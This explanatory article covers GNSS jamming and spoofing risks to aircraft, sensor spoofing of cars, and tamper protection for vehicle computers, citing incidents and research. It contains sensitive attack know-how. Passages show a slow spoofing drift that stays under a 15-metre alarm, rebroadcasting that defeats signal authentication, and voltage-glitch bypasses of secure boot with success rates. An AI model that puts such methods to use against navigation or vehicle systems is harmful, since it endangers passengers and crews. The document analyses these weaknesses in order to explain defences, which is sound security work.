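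America's GPS and Europe's Galileo are global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, the time and data about its orbit. The receiver measures how long the code took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

The receiver's own clock is not that accurate, so its error becomes a fourth unknown alongside the three coordinates of position. For each satellite:

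measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns. With more than four, it can test whether the measurements agree by leaving out one satellite at a time. If the measurements agree only when satellite 7 is left out, that satellite is probably faulty. Engineers designed this test, called RAIM, to detect faulty satellites. RAIM finds nothing wrong when an attacker fakes all the signals consistently, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials.

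GNSS signals are easy to overpower because the satellites orbit about 20,200 km up. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 km away needs only about a millionth of a satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong. Spoofers often jam the genuine signals and then transmit slightly stronger false ones, and the receiver's signal quality still looks normal.

The effects of spoofing can continue after it stops. A receiver stores each satellite's orbital data until an expiry time, which a spoofer can set hours ahead. The receiver may then seem to recover, but go wrong again when satellites for which it has stored false data rise above the horizon. OPSGROUP thinks this could explain why the reported track of a United flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 jumped about for the whole journey. A full restart clears the false data, but most receivers keep it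 when they restart themselves.

### How one false position spreads

Modern terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a stored map. False values can trigger a "pull up" warning at cruising altitude, sometimes long after the spoofing has stopped. An older type of system measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, so GPS spoofing doesn't affect it, but it gives less notice. OPSGROUP ranks the damage to terrain warnings as its greatest safety concern, partly because crews who hear many false warnings may ignore a real one.

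The risk of deceived sensors weakens the proposal to give a computer the final say over descents into terrain. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) counts 15,023 terrain alerts during cruise between January 2023 and September 2024, in flight data collected by IATA, the airlines' trade association. A computer that relied on the same inputs and had authority to climb might have taken control on many of those flights.

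Spoofing also affects other systems through the aircraft's clock. If the clock jumps to the wrong date, some air traffic control systems reject the aircraft's text messages as too old or dated in the future. A command link that checks timestamps has the same weakness.

A false GPS position can interfere with the use of equipment that is working properly. The flight management system stores the locations of ground radio beacons, and it may reject the nearest ones because the false position makes them seem too far away. Some weather radars take GPS data from the terrain warning system. Pilots can usually set the flight management system to ignore GPS, but OPSGROUP warns that this does not protect the terrain warnings or the weather radar. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation* adds that interference has affected systems that nobody had recognised as dependent on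 GNSS.

In September 2023 a spoofed signal nearly led a private Embraer jet into Iran without clearance, according to The Wall Street Journal (2024).

### How common is interference?

Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, according to OPSGROUP. Between 15 July and 15 August 2024 it affected about 41,000 flights. Nearly all the spoofing came from military units trying to confuse drones, missiles or ships, and OPSGROUP found no example of a deliberate attack on a civil aircraft.

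ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a 2025 paper for the agency's assembly, agrees that interference near conflict zones did not appear to target civil aviation, and adds that many other cases have no connection with a conflict zone. According to Travel Tomorrow, governments around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected about 123,000 aircraft between January and April 2025, and that it had affected 27.4% of the region's flights in April.

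The often-cited figure of 36,253 incidents comes from IATA, although Faqir presented it at an ICAO meeting. It combines 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024. That is 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights, while automatic recordings from the same period show about 80 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights. The two datasets may cover different airlines, but the gap suggests that crews report only a small fraction of incidents.

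IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives lower rates, rising from 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Because the sources give different rates, the trend is more reliable than any single figure. Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming and has grown faster. Spoofing reports rose 193% from 2023 to 2025 and jamming reports rose 67%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

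### Denver and Dallas, 2022

Two long GPS disruptions in the United States happened far from any war. The first began near Denver on 21 January 2022 and lasted 33 hours, according to CISA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022). It affected the area within 50 nautical miles of the airport. *GNSS Interference Detection and Localization using ADS-B Data* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also affected railways and emergency services, and that the US communications regulator eventually found an unauthorised transmitter and shut it down.

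CISA's investigation of the Denver incident found that the source was transmitting on the GPS frequency unintentionally, according to London Economics' *GNSS disruption in major US airports* (2024). GAO describes the incident as a jamming attack, but CISA's account is more specific and probably more accurate.

The second disruption, near Dallas in October 2022, lasted 44 hours and stopped by itself. Nobody found the source, according to RNT Foundation's *DHS Report on Denver Jamming*. GAO attributes the disruption to spoofing, while GPS World calls it jamming. Without the transmitter, nobody can say whether the interference was deliberate.

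Accounts of the harm differ too. GAO counts more than 230 delayed departures at Dallas, but London Economics' *High level assessment of the impact of GNSS disruption* (2024) found no observable impact at either airport, which it attributes to their backup systems. Both could be right, since a busy airport has many delays on an ordinary day.

### The New Mexico crash of May 2026

At 00:15 on 14 May 2026, a King Air C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing both pilots and both flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's briefing had included a notice about it. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) records these facts but does not give a cause. Investigators expect to publish their final report in 2027, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026).

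About eight minutes after take-off, the pilot told air traffic control that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading. The controller guided the aircraft by radar and asked a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. Tracking data returned to normal at 00:07. A minute later the crew said they could see Ruidoso, the town they were flying to, and the controller cleared them to land visually, which made the crew responsible for avoiding terrain. The supervisor then told the military it could resume jamming.

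The Capitan Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The sky was clear, but there was no moon. The aircraft descended towards the airport, started to climb about 40 seconds before the last recorded position, and hit the ground at an elevation of about 9,950 feet.

The preliminary report does not say whether the crew lost GPS again after the jamming resumed. A separate GPS tracker on board recorded positions throughout the flight, so at least one receiver kept working. The safety consultant John Cox told ABC News that losing GPS should not cause the loss of an aircraft and that other factors must have been involved.

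Other experts said the pilots could have used ground-based navigation. The airport has an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft with radio beams from beside the runway. But the chart prohibits the ILS approach when a crew cannot get the local altimeter setting, and the airport's automatic weather station was out of service. The NTSB does not say whether the crew had another source for the setting, so the approach may have been prohibited.

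Vasquez (2026), a New Mexico congressman, wrote to two cabinet secretaries that, according to preliminary reports, jamming had played a significant role in altering the pilot's flight path and instrumentation. The preliminary report partly supports this, because the crew lost GPS, asked for a heading and changed their request from a GPS approach to the ILS. *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, goes further and says that the NTSB treated jamming as a factor, but the preliminary report names no cause or contributing factor for the crash.

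The laboratory's director, Todd Humphreys, has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands range. He says that some of them involve spoofing, and that the Army put jammers around the edge to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civil aircraft. Jamming gives up availability to protect integrity, since a crew will usually notice the loss of GPS but may not notice a false position.

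### Galileo's delayed keys

Satellite signals are broadcasts, like ADS-B reports, so any receiver that held a shared key could forge a tag. Galileo avoids this by keeping each key secret until it is too late to misuse it. The scheme works as follows, with tiny numbers in place of real ones:

1. The operator picks a secret number, 5, and repeatedly squares it, divides by 77 and keeps the remainder. This gives the chain 5, 25, 9, 4. With numbers of realistic size, anyone can calculate forwards along the chain but nobody can work backwards.
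2. The operator signs the last number, 4, with a private key. Receivers check the signature using a public key that they already hold.
3. A satellite sends its orbit and clock data with a tag made from the key 9, which is still secret. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
4. About 30 seconds later, the satellite publishes 9. The receiver squares it, divides by 77 and gets 4, which shows that the key belongs to the signed chain. It then uses the key to check the stored tag.
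5. By then the satellite is making tags with 25. Anyone who has seen the 9 can forge a tag with it, but receivers no longer accept new data under that key.

The real system uses a standard cryptographic hash function instead of squaring. The receiver also needs a clock that is accurate to within about 30 seconds and is not set by the satellite signals. If a spoofer could slow the clock, the receiver might accept a tag made with a key that was already public.

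Galileo began offering this service in July 2025, but ICAO does not expect its standards for Galileo authentication to apply until 2029, and its roadmap puts the technology in the period from 2030 onwards, according to Alnadaf (2026), in *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*. Aircraft also need receivers that can use several satellite systems, and ICAO does not expect those receivers to enter service until 2032–2035.

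Authentication will not stop an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine satellite navigation signals. The authentication tags prove who wrote the orbit and clock data, but the receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. If an attacker receives the real signals 100 km away and retransmits them, they reach the aircraft at most about two-thirds of a millisecond late, far too little for a 30-second clock check to detect. Every tag is valid, yet the aircraft's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna. The attacker can also produce other false positions by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount.

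### Antennas, inertial sensors and ground stations

An antenna with several elements can detect some rebroadcasts by measuring the direction each signal comes from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, but a single transmitter on the ground sends all its false signals from one direction. The antenna can also reduce its sensitivity in that direction, which helps against jamming. An attacker with several transmitters is harder to block. Airlines would also have to fit and certify new antennas and receivers.

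Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer uses these measurements to track position from a known starting point. A radio transmitter on the ground can't imitate the movement of the aircraft. But small errors accumulate, typically reaching about one nautical mile after an hour in an airliner. Many newer units use GPS to correct this drift, so spoofing can corrupt their main output. They also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect unless the crew set the starting point from a false GPS reading.

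Ground-based beacons give aircraft a position or a direction without satellites. ICAO wants countries to keep enough of them to cover GNSS failures. The beacons are much closer than satellites and have much stronger signals, but those signals also lack authentication. In 2019, researchers at Northeastern University used false ILS signals to guide a simulated aircraft away from the runway's centreline.

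Adding more satellite systems protects a receiver less than it seems to. A receiver that compares GPS with Galileo can detect an attack that targets only one of them, but a spoofer can imitate both. OPSGROUP expects the additional systems to help only until spoofers change their settings. Several radio channels that share one key have a similar weakness.

### A check that a patient attacker can pass

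Suppose a controller updates its position estimate each second using inertial sensors, then compares the estimate with the GNSS position. If they differ by more than 15 metres, the controller raises an alarm and ignores GNSS. Otherwise it moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards the GNSS position to correct the inertial drift.

A spoofer who suddenly moves the GNSS position by 500 metres triggers the alarm at once. A more patient one starts with no error and adds one metre every second. Each correction removes a tenth of the gap, and the next second adds another metre:

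next gap = 0.9 × current gap + 1

The gap stops growing when it reaches 10 metres, because a tenth of 10 metres equals the one metre that the spoofer adds. The alarm never sounds, but the controller's real error keeps increasing. The table assumes perfect inertial sensors.

| Time | False GNSS offset | Gap seen by the check | Controller's real error | 15-metre alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 m | 6.5 m | 4 m | Silent |
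| 1 minute | 60 m | 10 m | 51 m | Silent |
| 5 minutes | 300 m | 10 m | 291 m | Silent |
| 10 minutes | 600 m | 10 m | 591 m | Silent |

After ten minutes the error is larger than the jump that the check caught. The check would miss any steady drift below 1.5 metres a second, because the gap settles at ten times the distance drifted each second.

If the controller corrected its estimate by only a hundredth of the gap each second, it would catch this attack after 17 seconds. But with such weak corrections, ordinary inertial drift of one nautical mile an hour, about half a metre a second, would by itself widen the gap towards 50 metres and set off the alarm even when the signals were genuine. A real controller can estimate and remove some of the drift, but a spoofer can try to make the attack look like drift.

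The check fails because the false signal gradually corrects the estimate it is compared with. An independent reference would limit the error. For example, the controller could also calculate a position from ground beacons, accurate to 200 metres, and raise an alarm when its estimate differs from this by more than 300 metres. If the beacon position is exactly right, the alarm sounds after a little over five minutes. At worst, the beacon position is wrong by 200 metres in the same direction as the estimate, and the alarm sounds before the estimate's error exceeds about 500 metres. A slower attack takes longer to detect but cannot push the error past that limit without raising the alarm.

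A position error of 500 metres is usually harmless in cruise, but a reference used for landing must be far more accurate because a runway may be only 45 metres wide. The reference must also stay independent of GPS, so the computer must not use GPS to decide which beacons to trust. ICAO's plans for the end of the decade include clocks that do not depend on GNSS and designs that stop one sensor from corrupting another.

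### False echoes on the road

Attackers can also send false signals to a car's lidar or radar. Lidar times the reflections of its laser pulses to map nearby objects, and radar does something similar with radio waves. If the sensor registers an attacker's light or radio waves as its own echoes, the measurement itself is false. This is a different problem from software misreading a genuine camera image.

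Takami Sato, Ryo Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar spoofing on moving cars in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025). Their roadside equipment tracked an approaching car and kept a laser aimed at its lidar from up to 110 metres away. The laser's false pulses overwrote the genuine reflections, so an obstacle disappeared from the lidar's data. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly the distance it needs to brake from that speed. The team also attacked a car controlled by widely used automated driving software.

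Some newer lidars vary their pulses so that they can recognise their own echoes, much as an authentication tag identifies a sender. An adapted version of the attack still worked against these lidars, although it required some knowledge of how they scan. The experiments show that the attack is possible at realistic speeds. However, they were done under controlled conditions, and the attacker needed a clear view of the car and accurate aim, so they do not show that the attack would be easy on a busy road.

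Radar can also be deceived. In 2024, David Hunt, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues at Duke University built a system called MadRadar that could add a false car to a radar's output or hide a real one, without knowing the radar's settings in advance.

A car can compare lidar with radar and cameras, but its designers must decide what it does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, one false echo can stop it in fast traffic. If it waits for two sensors to agree, an attacker can defeat the check by hiding a real obstacle from all but one of them. A cautious design might slow down while it gathers more measurements. A car can usually do this, but an aircraft close to landing often cannot.

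### What a crew can fall back on, and what a controller can

When a crew has lost track of its position, air traffic controllers can use radar to give it headings. During interference in Idaho in 2019, a passenger aircraft drifted towards a mountain until a radar controller noticed. An automatic system could follow such headings too, but only if it accepted instructions by voice or text, and voice and text links usually have no authentication.

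| Fallback | Human crew | Automatic controller |
|---|---|---|
| Radar headings | Can ask by radio and question a strange answer | Needs a trustworthy link and software to follow the headings |
| View outside | Useful by day, unreliable on a dark night | Needs cameras or other sensors, and software that interprets them correctly |
| Inertial position | Must notice the problem and select it | Can compare it with GNSS every second |
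| Ground beacons | Can tune them by hand | Can use them if the aircraft has the equipment and the software does not reject them |
| Suspicious warnings | Can judge the context, but may learn to ignore real ones | Applies the same rule each time, right or wrong |

Controllers and crews each have advantages in detecting deception. A controller can check its sensors continuously and could detect a small disagreement that a busy crew would miss. A crew can use evidence that nobody planned for, such as a coastline in the wrong place or another pilot reporting the same trouble.

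Automatic systems designed for an incapacitated pilot have fewer options, because nobody on board may be able to help. If Garmin's Autoland loses GPS, it flies straight on until the signal returns. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. At 200 knots, an aircraft covers 100 nautical miles in that time, perhaps towards high ground or away from its only suitable runway. Spoofing is even harder to handle, because the receiver may never indicate that it has lost the real signal.

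## Can the on-board computer be protected from tampering?

An attacker who can change a controller's software could make it accept any authentication tag, or widen a position alarm's limit from 15 metres to 15 kilometres. The altered program could also behave normally until a chosen date, so a test flight before then would not reveal the change. Engineers try to prevent this with a chain of checks that begins when the computer switches on.

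### From the first instruction to the operating system

The chain starts from the root of trust, the hardware or code whose correctness every later check assumes. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) explains that in a vehicle computer this usually includes protected storage for keys and a short program that the factory builds permanently into the chip. Many chips also contain a hardware security module, a small separate processor that stores secret keys and calculates with them, so the keys never reach the main processor.

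Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs the company's driver-assistance software, is a concrete example. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, describe how its latest version starts:

1. The permanent program reads Tesla's root certificate from an ordinary memory chip and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the certificate.
2. It compares this hash with one stored in the processor and stops if they differ.
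3. It uses the root certificate to check a second certificate, and the second to check a third, which contains the public key for software signatures.
4. With that key it checks the signature on the first replaceable program, then starts it.
5. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system.

In secure boot, the computer checks the software's signature before running it. An attacker can rewrite the memory chip but cannot produce a signature that passes. A vehicle can also safely download updates over a hostile network if it checks their signatures before installing them.

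Each link in the chain establishes something narrower than "the software is safe":

| Step | What success establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | The first program and key are the factory's | The chip has no design flaw, and nobody disturbed it as it ran |
| Secure boot | Every program had an approved signature when it started | The signing key is secret and the checking code is correct |
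| Signed update | The holder of the signing key approved this file | That holder is honest and tested the file properly |
| Rollback protection | The software is no older than a stored minimum version | Nobody can lower the minimum or start software without this check |
| Remote attestation | A device with a particular key reported particular software | The key is still only in that device, and the software has not changed since |

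Secure boot can also reject a genuine program if a memory fault has changed a single bit of it. A controller that restarts in flight might then be unable to start again. Tesla's memory chip reduces this risk by holding two copies of the certificates and the first programs to run.

### Old software with a valid signature

Suppose version 7 of a controller's software has a serious flaw and version 8 fixes it. The manufacturer signed both, so version 7 still passes every signature check if an attacker reinstalls it. To prevent this, the vehicle stores the lowest version number it will accept and raises that number over time.

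A check against old software versions can be bypassed if it is in the wrong place. Synacktiv's *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector* describes a home car charger that at first had no such check. Tesla added a minimum version number, but only the update program compared it with the new file's version. The boot loader, which chooses what to start, checked signatures but not version numbers. Synacktiv's researchers found an order of ordinary update steps that left an old, signed version ready to start. They recommended moving the check into the boot loader, which Tesla's updates did not normally replace. Tesla has since fixed the flaw.

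The stored number needs protection too. Some devices keep it in a protected area of a memory chip, which accepts new data only with a valid authentication tag. Fukami and Buurke (2024), in *Keyless Entry*, aimed electromagnetic pulses at three such chips and overwrote the protected area in two of them without knowing the key. Vehicles use this general type of chip, but the researchers did not test a vehicle.

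Raising the minimum also prevents the operator from going back to version 7 if version 8 turns out to crash in cold weather. The manufacturer can wait until version 8 has flown for a while before raising the minimum, but attackers can still use the old flaw in the meantime. The manufacturer can also correct that flaw in version 7 and release the result as version 9, but this takes time, and aircraft may be grounded until it is done.

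### Asking a computer what it is running

Secure boot runs its check inside the vehicle. Remote attestation lets someone outside, such as an airline before departure, check the result. Medam and Bruce note that cars mostly use secure boot, while general-purpose computers more often record measurements for later checks.

The computer keeps a running record in a protected register. Before each program starts, it updates the register:

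new value = hash(old value, hash of the program)

The register's final value depends on every program and on their order. The airline then sends the computer a fresh random number. The computer uses a protected key to sign this number together with the register's value, and the airline compares that value with the one it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid response.

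If a thief extracts the signing key, a different computer can give the correct answer while the real one runs something else. Attestation also describes the software only as it was at startup. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can take it over without changing the register, so a later answer would still look correct.

The check is most useful before departure, when an aircraft whose computer fails it can be kept on the ground. If the computer fails the check over an ocean, it may be flying the aircraft at the time, and switching it off could be worse than leaving it on.

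### Physical attacks

An attacker with a vehicle computer on a workbench controls its power supply, clock and temperature, can try the same attack a million times, and can buy another unit if this one breaks. A server, by contrast, sits in a guarded building, where its operator can limit guesses, watch for odd behaviour and disconnect an intruder. The attacker may never need to touch the target vehicle, because a second-hand unit of the same type contains the same software. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) also count the owner as a possible attacker, who has unlimited time and may want to defeat a speed limiter.

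Physical attacks take several forms:

- **Probing** means connecting to wires or test ports to read data or change it. Engineers need such ports during development and sometimes leave them open in the finished product.
- **Leakage** reveals a secret through timing, power use or radio emissions. Suppose a device checks an eight-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the difference needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, instead of up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹.
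- **Fault injection** disturbs the chip with a brief drop in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse, so that it may skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction is the one that stops the computer after a failed signature check, the computer starts the attacker's software.

Breier and Hou estimate that equipment for voltage attacks costs tens of dollars and equipment for electromagnetic attacks a few hundred. They examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. They chose the ten studies by hand, and all ten attacks succeeded, so the counts don't measure how often such attacks fail. The counts do support closing test ports before paying for expensive laboratory tests of the cryptography.

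Safety features offer less protection against tampering than one might expect. Some safety controllers run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results. According to Breier and Hou, earlier experiments disturbed such chips even though they were certified for the strictest automotive safety level. The comparison works well against random faults in one core, but a disturbance of a shared power supply can affect both.

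### Six seconds per success

Kühnapfel and colleagues attacked the Autopilot computer at the second step of its start-up, when it compares the hash of the root certificate with the stored value. They substituted their own certificate and briefly lowered the processor's voltage during the comparison. When this worked, the computer treated their certificate as Tesla's, and every later check accepted software they had signed.

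They made 60,083 attempts, of which 292 succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts a second, the series took half an hour, with a success about every six seconds. They tested only one processor, after removing components from its circuit board.

Checking the hash more than once would slow the attack. The table is based on the assumptions that the attacker must defeat every check in the same start-up and that each disturbance has an independent 1 in 206 chance of working.

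| Checks to defeat | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 206 | 6 seconds |
| Two | 42,000 | 21 minutes |
| Three | 8.7 million | 3 days |

Protection that takes three days to break would stop a thief in a car park but not a laboratory. A chip can also detect abnormal voltages or lock itself permanently after too many failed starts. A permanent lock is risky in an aircraft because a faulty power supply could trigger it.

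The researchers extracted a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers and another that protects the driving software's machine-learning data. The processor's deepest keys seemed safe. They advise keeping keys in hardware slots that software can use but never read.

Tesla had released no statement when the group presented an earlier version of the research in Hamburg, according to Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*. The attack on the newer computer was mostly the same, and the researchers found no new defences against it. But Tesla introduced that computer in 2023, so it had probably finished the design before the Hamburg talk. A permanent program also can't be fixed, because it can't be altered. Hackread, citing Der Spiegel, reports that attacks on other people's parked Teslas are unlikely because the method needs a laboratory.

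### One key for the fleet or one for each vehicle

The damage from opening one computer depends largely on what else its secrets unlock. Suppose 10,000 vehicles share a secret key, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of falling to somebody who extracts it. The chance that at least one does so in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If all the vehicles share a key, extracting it from one exposes the whole fleet, so on average about 6,300 vehicles are exposed after a year. With a separate key in each vehicle, the average is one.

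Breier and Hou describe a 2016 study of one manufacturer group that used the same cryptographic master keys in many car models. Researchers read the keys from a control unit with standard programming tools. They could then clone a driver's remote control after recording a single signal from it.

Separate keys help less if every vehicle has the same software flaw. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) describes how Willem Melching and Greg Hogan examined that car's power steering unit. The car was an early one with SecOC, a standard for authenticating messages between a car's own computers. Each car had its own key, and using fault injection on every car would have been impractical. But the researchers used fault injection on one unit to extract its software, and found a weakness in the update code. They could then read the key from other cars of that model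 through an ordinary connection to the car's network.

A vehicle doesn't need to store a secret to check signatures. Breier and Hou apply this to a hypothetical gateway, a computer that passes messages between a car's networks. In the first design, every gateway contains the same secret for authorising mechanics. Breier and Hou replace that secret with a public key and give the mechanics certificates. Opening a gateway then reveals nothing that helps to forge a certificate, although the owner might still use fault injection to skip the check on that one vehicle.

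The private signing key stays with the manufacturer. It is the most valuable key because every vehicle accepts software signed with it. The manufacturer can keep it in a security module and require two employees to approve each signature.

Common risk ratings can hide the difference between a key shared across a fleet and a key used by one vehicle. Breier and Hou found that two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434, the main automotive cybersecurity standard, rate any attack that needs physical access as "very low" in feasibility. Under both methods, extracting a fleet-wide key through an open test port gets the same rating as extracting a key from well-tested protective hardware.

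### Mechanics, suppliers and manufacturers

A maintenance port that lets a mechanic load software also helps an intruder who reaches it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) orders owners of certain Global business jets to install locks on network interfaces within six months. It covers 1,313 aircraft on the US register and estimates the cost at $887 per aircraft, including an hour's work. It follows Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025) on "Unsecured maintenance ports", which aims to prevent unapproved physical access.

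The FAA sent the order to known owners in July 2025 and published it the following February. It skipped the usual public comment period because it considered the danger too urgent, although Bombardier's instructions for fitting most of the locks date from July 2022. Both regulators considered an unlocked port unsafe, but their orders don't explain what someone could do through one, report an attack or establish that anyone could have controlled a jet that way.

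A mechanic with authorized access to the on-board computer can tamper with it even if it is locked. An airline can limit this risk by giving each mechanic a personal credential, recording every change and having a second person check the installed software. Remote attestation before departure could provide that check, as long as the mechanic who installed the software cannot edit the list of approved software.

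Suppliers have a different kind of access. Medam and Bruce describe separate root keys for the chip maker and the vehicle manufacturer, so that a break-in at one does not expose the other's keys. Separate keys don't help if a supplier delivers software with a hidden function and the manufacturer signs it. Independent review might find the function. If two teams built the program from the same source code and compared the results, they would detect tampering during the build, but not in the source code.

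### The Norwegian bus test

The manufacturer's own access became a public issue in Norway in 2025. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. They were a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

The Chinese bus, unlike the Dutch one, could receive software updates by radio. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that its maker, Yutong, had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider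 fixed them.

Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter was more cautious, describing a connection to important equipment and what someone could do with it. It did not report any experiment in which Yutong stopped a bus, any sign that Yutong ever intended to, or any remote steering.

Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions. This account conflicts with Ruter's finding about the power supply. Approval is a weaker safeguard if it depends on the manufacturer's procedures, because a dishonest employee or an intruder at the company could ignore them.

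Ruter responded with a barrier under its own control. The bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can isolate it easily. It can also delay updates and inspect them before they reach the bus. Inspection will catch an unexpected file more reliably than a well-hidden function, and delaying updates also delays security fixes. Ruter expects later generations of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

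### From the entertainment unit to the brakes

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile phone network while Andy Greenberg, a Wired reporter who had agreed to the demonstration, drove it on a highway near St. Louis. From a house miles away, they turned on the wipers and the radio, then disabled the accelerator, slowing the car to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed.

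The researchers entered through the entertainment unit, which accepted connections from the mobile network without authentication. The unit's main processor could not send messages to the brakes, but a neighbouring chip was connected to the control networks and accepted new software without checking a signature. They rewrote that chip's software from the entertainment unit. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator blocked the connections.

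Researchers still find routes of this kind, and a patch usually follows. A flaw in a Tesla Model 3 let a nearby attacker use the tyre-pressure system to run code in another module and send arbitrary messages on the car's internal network, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Tesla fixed it in 2024. eSecurity Planet's *Tesla Fixes TCU USB Flaw Allowing Root Access* describes how a USB port could give full control of a Tesla's mobile communications unit. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2026) found that false base stations could hijack the mobile connections of a Model 3 and a Cybertruck. This would bring an attacker closer to the car's computers but would not by itself give control of them.

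Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* that researchers demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws in three days at a contest in January 2026. Many of the targets were chargers, but SecurityWeek (2026) also lists Tesla's entertainment system. Such contests pay people to find flaws in products of their choice, so the total does not measure how safe an average car is, but it suggests that designers should expect at least one connected computer to be compromised.

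If an attacker takes over a car's entertainment unit, a gateway can limit the damage by letting the unit read the car's speed but discarding any brake command it sends. Airliners use similar separation, with passenger entertainment on a different network from flight controls. When both functions share one computer, the separation depends on software, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the software enforces it.

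Gateways can also be attacked. In a 2023 study that Breier and Hou include, researchers used electromagnetic pulses to bypass the update checks on gateways from two manufacturers and ran their own code. A takeover system is even harder to secure, because the gateway must let its commands through to the brakes, engines and steering, so anybody who controls the system can send those commands too.

### Authentication inside the vehicle

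Most cars connect their control units with CAN, a shared network on which any unit can send a message that appears to come from another. Thieves exploit this by attaching their own device to the wires. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6785* (2025) describes how someone could control remote-start functions on a Tesla Model 3 running older software through wiring that can be reached from outside the car.

SecOC adds an authentication tag and a counter to messages, but a traditional CAN message carries only 64 bits of data. One standard configuration uses 24 bits for the tag and 8 for part of the counter, which leaves half for the contents. At the earlier rate of 100 guesses a second, an attacker would have about a 2% chance of forging a message within an hour. That would be far too high for a command that shuts down an engine, although a receiver can raise an alarm after a few wrong tags. Newer versions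 of CAN have room for longer tags.

Newer network standards, MACsec and CANsec, protect each link in hardware. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) notes that they block a device that an attacker plugs into the network, unless the attacker knows the keys. As with ADS-B, a shared key would let one compromised unit impersonate the others. Signing every message would prevent this, but typical control units are too slow to do it.

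Authentication tags cannot keep the network available. Breier and Hou point out that any unit on a CAN segment can block the others by constantly sending high-priority messages. Critical equipment therefore needs a separate network or a safe way to operate alone.

### Repairs, investigations and emergency stops

Authentication makes it harder to fit a spare part. Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020) states that certain replacement control units cannot communicate on the car's network until somebody writes a security key to them. This blocks a thief's device, but it also blocks a working second-hand part if the mechanic lacks the manufacturer's tool. A vehicle may last 20 years, and if its manufacturer closes the service that supplies keys, owners may be unable to repair it. Melching and Hogan's aim was to run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on cars where SecOC had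 blocked it, not to steal cars.

Tamper protection can also keep out accident investigators. The Autopilot researchers argue in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* that Tesla's protection makes it harder for outsiders to get camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that the opportunity for independent analysis is disappearing. They have an interest in preserving it, but a manufacturer whose product may have caused a crash should not be the only party able to read the evidence.

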